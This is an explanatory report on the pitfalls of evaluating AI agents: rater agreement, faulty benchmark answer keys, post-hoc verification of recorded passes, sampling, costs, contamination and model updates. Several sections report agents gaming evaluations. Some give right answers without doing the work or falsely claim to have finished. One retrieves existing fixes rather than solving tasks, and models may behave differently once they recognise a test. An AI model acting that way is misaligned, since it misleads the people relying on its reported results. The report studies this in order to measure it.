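Models scored 68.5% on *DistressBench*'s multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on its single-turn ones. To find out where the longer conversations went wrong, Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual replies on a three-point scale and say whether each was fit to send. The clinicians' agreement beyond chance, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The same clinicians had reached 0.64 when they marked the final replies against written criteria. Rein and colleagues withdrew the ratings of individual turns and make no claim about where the conversations deteriorated.

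Kappa can be as low as 0.03 even when clinicians agree about most replies, because chance agreement is high when nearly every reply gets the same label. For example, the clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a final reply met the criteria for disclaimers, such as saying that the chatbot wasn't a clinician, but kappa was only 0.27 because replies rarely met them. Still, a kappa near zero means that when one clinician objected to a reply, the others were hardly more likely than chance to object to the same one. Anyone who used such ratings to attribute a failure to the chatbot's second reply would mostly be reporting one person's opinion.

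The gap between 0.03 and 0.64 probably comes partly from the questions, as well as from the position of the replies. "Is this reply safe?" requires more personal judgement than "Does it give the number of a crisis line?" Even on final replies, kappa was 0.77 for criteria about practical resources but 0.33 for criteria about recognising the user's distress. The guidelines didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or only respond to it.

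People can agree about single steps when the categories are concrete. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators sorted 2,264 actions taken by computer-use agents into those that served the user's task and three kinds that didn't. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84. A wrong click may also be easier to recognise than an unhelpful sentence.

A bad step in a failed run may not have caused the failure, since the run might have failed anyway. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for the decisive error in failed runs, which averaged 29 steps on τ²-bench and 120 on SWE-bench Pro. They relied on reading the trajectory and suggestions from three models, and didn't test their judgments by changing the step and rerunning the task. A stronger test would replace the suspect step, run the rest of the task many times, and compare the success rate with reruns that keep the original step.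 One rerun of each would prove little because agents' results vary so much.

### Faulty answer keys and tests

A grader that follows its instructions perfectly will still be wrong if the instructions are. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, as Rabanser and colleagues report. The team behind *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* checked the tasks separately and counted 25, including 20 of the same ones:

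| Type of error | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The answer key contradicts the airline's policy | 9 |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 |
| The database, a tool or the grading is faulty | 8 |

In five of the nine tasks with a contradictory key, the agent could match the key only by making a cancellation that the policy forbade. An agent that rightly refused would fail, which is the reverse of what happened with Im's judges.

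GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same audit using transcripts of failed runs. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude found 24, but they also flagged 12 and 9 tasks, respectively, that the human auditors considered sound. The models are accurate enough to list tasks for people to check, but not to delete tasks automatically.

Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled agents' five-run success rate. But the audit was always likely to raise scores, because the human auditors began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, and the models reviewed only failed runs. Both methods would be poor at finding answer keys that accept bad work, and correcting such keys would lower scores.

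A wrong answer key affects measures other than accuracy. If an agent solves a task, says it is confident and gets marked wrong, it looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks noticeably improved agents' calibration but didn't reliably improve their consistency or robustness.

Coding benchmarks use automated tests in place of an answer key. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

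- In 35.5%, the tests required a detail of the solution that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a new function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single problem, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

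The 59.4% applies only to these 138 tasks, which were among the hardest. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, yet Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June. Models must be meeting some of the unstated requirements by guessing them or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 was remembering. It solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later version of the software, where the required feature had appeared.

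OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the share at 27.4%, and a separate review by engineers put it at 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so any broken tasks the filter missed would raise the total.

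Some of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, where tests were too strict and descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. In other tasks, the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found. Tests that check too little inflate scores, while the other faults lower them, so the net effect on a model's score isn't clear. Even sound tests don't measure the code quality that maintainers cared about in METR's study.

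### Checking passes after the fact

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, take passes that a benchmark has already recorded and put each through four checks:

1. Does the benchmark's own grader pass the saved work when it runs again?
2. Can the answer be traced to something the agent computed or read?
3. Is the agent's claim to have finished the job true?
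4. Does the task get the same grade (pass, partial or fail) in five runs?

They applied the checks to Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' solutions, and to Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command-line environment. They tested five models on each benchmark, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both. The table shows how many recorded passes failed each check, and a pass can appear in several rows:

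| | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score not reproduced | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traced | 31 | 19 |
| False claim | 7 | 12 |
| Grade varied over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| **Cleared all four** | **19 (22.6%)** | **76 (42.2%)** |

Some of the 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that didn't clear all four checks may have been deserved, because a pass that nobody can verify also counts as a failure. Of the 34 passes whose scores weren't reproduced, the grader rejected the saved work in 23. In ten, the grader couldn't run outside its original environment, and one remained unverified for another reason. Leaving out those ten raises the share that cleared all four checks only to 25.7%, so they don't explain most of the shortfall.

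Of the 31 untraced answers, Sediqin and colleagues classed 22 as unearned, meaning roughly that the agent gave the right answer without doing the work the task required. The other nine had no verdict, mostly because there was nothing suitable to trace. A model judge made most of the unearned verdicts. The researchers checked by hand all of those on Terminal-Bench, and all of those for two of the five models on Agents' Last Exam, and agreed with every one. An unearned verdict means that the run contains no sign of the necessary work, but it doesn't establish that the model intended to cheat. Likewise, a false claim doesn't show that the model knew the claim was false.

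A pass that fails the fourth check may still be genuine, since an agent that usually succeeds at a task will often fail at least once in five runs. A failure in another run doesn't make the work from a successful run any worse, although a company choosing an agent should care how consistently it succeeds. On Terminal-Bench, this check accounts for most of the failures, and 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 passes fail it.

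Five runs also give a noisy result. In one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades varied on 25% of 87 tasks. When the researchers reran 50 of those tasks under the same conditions, its grades varied on 46% of them.

Clearing all four checks doesn't guarantee a sound result either. When Sediqin and colleagues planted unearned answers to test the second check, it caught nearly all of one kind and missed nearly all of another. On Agents' Last Exam, the fourth check only tests whether the five new runs agree with one another, not whether they match the recorded score. One of the 19 passes that cleared all four checks was a run with full marks by Gemini 3.6 Flash, which then scored zero on the same task five times in a row.

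## Choosing tasks, paying for runs and keeping results current

Suppose an airline wants an agent to answer customers' messages on its website. Public benchmarks can help the airline decide which models to try first, but they don't contain its policies or its customers' requests. To find out whether the agent is ready, the airline needs its own test, and each task costs money to write, run and grade.

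### Drawing tasks from real requests

The airline could take a random sample of a whole year's requests, since customers ask about different things in December and in March, but the sample would contain few of the requests where mistakes do the most damage. If 5% of requests are to cancel a booking, a sample of 100 will include only about five of them.

It is better to include more of the rare, risky requests and correct for this afterwards. The figures below are invented:

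| Type of request | Share of real requests | Tasks in the test | Agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information about a booking | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Change to a booking | 15% | 30 | 80% |
| Cancellation | 5% | 30 | 60% |

The agent passes 78 of the 100 tasks, but this is lower than the success rate customers would see, because cancellations are six times as common in the test as in reality. If type *j* makes up a share *f<sub>j</sub>* of real requests and the agent succeeds on a share *s<sub>j</sub>* of them, then

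success rate in use = Σ<sub>j</sub> *f<sub>j</sub>s<sub>j</sub>*

This comes to 87%.

The airline can also weight failures by how much they matter. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) gives airline tasks an impact score of 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for a change that needs payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 for looking something up. With scores of 1, 4 and 5 for the three types in the table, cancellations account for 15% of the failures but a third of the weighted damage. The scores are a matter of judgement, and nobody has shown that a wrong cancellation is five times as bad as a wrong answer. The airline could instead weight each kind of mistake by what it usually costs to fix.

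Chat logs leave out customers who phoned or gave up, and people may write differently to an AI agent than they did to human staff. To turn a logged request into a task, somebody also has to set up a matching database, write down what the customer knows and wants, and decide which outcomes are acceptable.

Customers also gave the airline their names, passport details and reasons for travel only so that they could get help with a flight. The airline should check what its customers have agreed to, and ask them if testing isn't covered. Asking for consent can skew the sample, since customers who agree may differ from those who refuse. The airline can reduce the privacy risk by keeping only the structure of a request and inventing the people, dates and bookings. Deleting names may not be enough, because the rest of a conversation can still reveal sensitive facts about a person.

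Finally, the airline should hide some tasks from the people who improve the agent, or they may fix only the cases they have seen. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the agent benchmarks it reviewed had no suitable set of held-back tasks.

### A budget for 2,000 runs

Suppose the airline tests the agent on 100 tasks in four conditions: normal requests, reworded requests, faulty tools and an impatient customer. With five runs per task in each condition, it needs 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 runs, twenty times as many as a single pass through the tasks. If each run costs $2, the total is $4,000 instead of $200.

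Human checks add about $670 if an employee who costs $40 an hour spends ten minutes on each of 100 transcripts. Testing a second agent doubles the cost of the runs. Repeating the test every month for one agent brings the cost of the runs to $48,000 a year.

The assumed $2 is close to the average in a large public project. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, lists the median costs on the leaderboard, and the last column below multiplies them by twenty:

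| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost per task | One pass | Twenty passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | $0.44 | $22 | $440 |
| GAIA | 165 | $0.85 | $140 | $2,800 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $0.92 | $276 | $5,520 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 | $3.26 | $163 | $3,260 |

Costs also vary between models. Princeton's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* shows that one pass with o4-mini cost $11.36 and one with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $180.49, although the models scored 56% and 54%. These are 2025 models, and the costs ignore the discounts that companies give for repeated text.

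More recent figures suggest that the airline might pay less than $2. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, continuously runs the airline tasks from the successor to *τ-bench*. In early December 2026, models cost between $0.002 and $2.91 a task, most of them under $1. GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 80.0% at $0.39 a task, so 2,000 runs would cost $780. MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 77.9% at $0.015 a task, or $30 for 2,000 runs. At that price, writing the tasks and checking the grades would cost far more than the runs.

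Outsiders who want to compare many agents can't avoid the larger bills. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything on the Princeton leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Spending less

Evaluators can save money by stopping runs whose result is already clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes software that uses an agent's steps so far to predict whether it will succeed, and ends the run once the prediction is certain enough. This used far fewer steps and tokens while largely preserving agents' success rates and ranking. But stopping early is a poor way to look for dangerous behaviour, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

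The airline can also stop the whole test early. If the agent succeeds on only 40 of 100 tasks in the first pass and the airline needs 80, it has no reason to pay for another 1,900 runs. Stopping as soon as a result looks good is riskier. If the airline compares two equally good versions after each of five passes and stops at the first statistically significant difference, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. It should therefore fix the stopping rule in advance and allow for the repeated checks.

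Another option is to run every task twice and rerun only those with one pass and one failure. This concentrates spending on visibly unstable tasks, but pooling all the runs gives a biased average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, it will pass both of the first two runs 64% of the time, and the airline will record 100% without rerunning the task. Averaged over all outcomes, including those that lead to reruns, the estimate is 86%. The airline should therefore calculate the average from the first two runs only, and use the reruns to investigate the unstable tasks.

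Maji and Ghose Chowdhury go further and choose each run separately. For every task, their method keeps a range of plausible failure rates that narrows as results come in. Before each run, it draws a random failure rate from each task's range, multiplies it by the task's impact score and runs the task with the highest product. A task with little data has a wide range, so it can still be chosen. The main version also predicts failure rates from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment.

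They tested this on 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline tasks. With 50 runs, the method found failures whose total impact was 86% of the maximum possible, compared with 25% when the runs were spread evenly. A simpler rule, which usually chose the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 82%. Finding the same failure again counts as much as finding a new one, so the 86% doesn't mean the method found most of the faulty tasks. A simple average of the chosen runs also wouldn't reliably estimate how often the agent fails, because the method favours tasks that go wrong.

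A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't show which agent is better. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the agents' ranking. It didn't preserve their absolute scores, so the method doesn't suit an airline that needs to know how often its agent will fail. Two versions of one agent may also be much closer in performance than the agents on a public leaderboard. *DeltaSelect* (2026) addresses that case by choosing a fixed set of tasks that fits a budget and running the actual agent on them before comparing a new version.

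According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the cost of some single-turn benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the ranking, but have cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

The airline could also test all 100 tasks under normal conditions and only the 30 riskiest in the other three. With five runs each, this takes 950 runs and costs $1,900 instead of $4,000, but the airline would learn less about how rewording or faulty tools affect ordinary requests.

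### Leaked answers and tasks that stop being useful

A model that has seen the test answers in training can score well without being able to do the work. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. This shows that all three had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

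Agents can also find answers during a run. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. After Cursor blocked the project's past changes and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing access to documentation that a programmer would be free to consult.

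Private tasks are safer, but the airline could still leak them itself. A developer might copy a failed test case into the agent's instructions as an example. Something similar happened at Princeton, where one of the scaffolds for τ-bench contained examples from the test. The team removed its results from the leaderboard in December 2025.

A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. The Terminal-Bench team treats an individual task as saturated when all the latest models solve it five times out of five. For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, including two that were saturated and two whose solutions had become public, and corrected 19 others.

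The airline shouldn't automatically do the same. A task that the agent always passes can't help the airline choose a model, but a later failure on that task can reveal that a change has broken something. The airline could keep those tasks in a separate set, run them less often, and add harder ones to the main test.

Over time, tasks can become incorrect as well as too easy. If the airline changes its refund policy, some of the old answer keys will reward the wrong action. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and notes that test environments can change after release because they depend on outside software. Correcting the defects raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents.

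Version numbers can show which old results are still comparable. In Terminal-Bench's system, a change to the first number means that everyone has to rerun the test, for example because the tasks have changed. A change to the second means that only the grading has changed, so evaluators can regrade saved runs. A change to the third means that old results are still valid.

### When the model or the setup changes

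The airline's results can also become outdated when the supplier changes the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models. All nine offer names tied to a version or date, but a general name can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published evaluations.

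Some changes appear only in the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. It finds prompts whose answers shift after even a tiny change to the model, then sends those prompts regularly.

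*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence that a model update can improve the average result while making some tasks fail. The airline could choose a dated version of the model where one is available, run a few prompts that are sensitive to model changes every day, and repeat the full test when the answers change.

The same model can get different scores on different computers. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Scores at the highest and lowest levels differed by 6 percentage points. Extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, they helped the agent solve problems it couldn't solve before.

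Limits on the model's own computation also affect scores. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests with modest limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. Raising the limit better shows what an agent can achieve, but the airline needs to know what it will achieve under the limits that apply in use. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows an agent up to eight hours for each task, which is longer than a customer will wait for a new seat. The airline should therefore test with its normal time limits and report them with the score.

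### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. In reasoning that OpenAI published from one of GPT-5.2's coding runs, the model wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A model that expects hidden tests while fixing a bug might concentrate on guessing what the tests require instead of thinking about what users need.

In the airline's test, the clues might be a customer called John Doe, a flight date that has already passed, or messages that are too well written. A model that detected them might follow the refund policy more carefully than it would with a real customer, so the test would understate rule-breaking. Or it might take more risks because no real booking is at stake, in which case the test would overstate rule-breaking.

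The airline can check for this by running the same tasks twice, once with details as realistic as possible and once with a note that the conversation is a test. If the agent breaks the rules less often when it sees the note, its ordinary test results may be too favourable as well. If the results are the same, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Reading its reasoning can help, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Comparing the test results with similar real conversations gives better evidence, but the airline can only do this after release.

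### The API and the product

Researchers usually test models through an API, a channel that lets their software send questions automatically. Most people use a product such as ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions, memory and other features. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tested how much this matters for health questions. They sent 50 questions from patients to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through the API and three times through ChatGPT, and matched the settings as closely as they could:

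| | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Asks the user for information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| States something it can't do | 10.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

ChatGPT asked for more information much more often than the API did with GPT-5.3, but much less often than the API did with GPT-5.4. A researcher who used the difference measured on GPT-5.3 to correct API results for GPT-5.4 would have made them worse. Requests for more information matter in medical conversations, as the British trial showed.

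The medical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, the medical concepts in two answers to the same question, such as diagnoses and tests, overlapped by an average of 65% when both answers came from the same channel and 62% when they came from different ones. API tests may therefore be a fair guide to which conditions a model mentions, even when they are a poor guide to how it deals with the patient. Pu and colleagues compared the answers with each other, so these results don't show which channel gave safer advice.

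They also tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for personal health questions. It activated for 42 of the 50 questions, and its answers to those were broadly similar to ordinary ChatGPT's. But all the tests used single questions without earlier conversations or medical records, and ChatGPT's answers could differ more from the API's when it has that information.

Outsiders can't fully recreate ChatGPT's settings because OpenAI doesn't publish them in enough detail. The airline doesn't have this problem with its own agent, so it should test the finished product, including any filters and stored customer details, not just the model behind it.

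### Releasing an agent in stages

No test can include every request that customers will make, so the airline should release the agent gradually. It could first send 1% of requests to the agent, then 10%, and then all of them. At each stage, staff would check for serious mistakes and be ready to switch the agent off.

Each stage needs to last long enough for problems to appear. At 1%, the agent handles 100 requests a day, so a mistake that happens once in 1,000 requests will appear about every ten days. By the rule of three, the agent would have to run for 30 days without that mistake to rule out a higher rate. At 10%, it would take three days, but more customers would be exposed. Some harm also takes longer to discover. For example, a customer might not find out that the agent booked the wrong date until they get to the airport.

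A gradual release doesn't by itself show whether the agent is better than what it replaced. If complaints fall after a new version arrives in January, that might be because the Christmas rush is over. The airline can separate the two effects by randomly giving some customers the old version and others the new one during the same period. It should assign versions by customer, not by conversation, so that nobody switches halfway through a problem.

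A useful outcome would be how often customers have to contact the airline again within a week. If 20% do so with the old version, the airline needs about 6,000 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. But the rate could fall without the service improving, because some customers might stop writing after giving up. User ratings can mislead too, as the GPT-4o episode showed. The airline would also need to check wrong refunds, cancelled bookings and a sample of the conversations.

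Tests before release can still catch faults before customers meet them. Anthropic first developed Claude Code using feedback from staff and users. It later added tests for narrow behaviours such as writing concisely, then for more complex ones such as writing needlessly elaborate code, and used them alongside monitoring and randomised comparisons. Anthropic notes that without such tests, a team has to wait for complaints and can't easily tell whether a change has really made the agent worse.

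### Reading real conversations

Real conversations can reveal risks that a standard test misses, because the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories. A program on each participant's own computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. The histories contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

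Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or below. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the health conversations were high-risk. Common problems included giving wrong or harmful advice and failing to send people to a doctor. In one case, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease.

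The researchers then gave Gemini a summary of what each person had revealed about their health in earlier conversations. They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 people. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had seemed safe became high-risk. Fitness advice changed most. A hard exercise plan may suit a healthy adult but not someone who said a month ago that they had just had surgery. A single-question test would not include that earlier conversation.

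Some of the increase may come from the grader. A list of illnesses could make a model judge more cautious even when the illnesses are irrelevant to the advice, just as the policy document made one of Im's judges stricter without making it more accurate. Giving Gemini another user's summary would help measure this effect. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but those ratings came from the first round, without the summaries. The study also measured only risk, and nobody knows how many people followed the advice or came to harm.

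The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The newer models didn't necessarily give worse advice. People may have asked them harder questions or talked to them for longer, and a longer conversation has more replies that could score 3 or below. A randomised comparison would largely remove differences in question difficulty, but only OpenAI could run one on ChatGPT's ordinary users.

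The participants were paid crowdworkers who were willing to share their histories, so the percentages don't apply to whole countries. A company that holds the logs can study far more people. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people with a method designed to protect their privacy. But outsiders can't check such an analysis without access to the data, and the company chooses what to study and publish. Outsiders can't always test the product themselves either. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.
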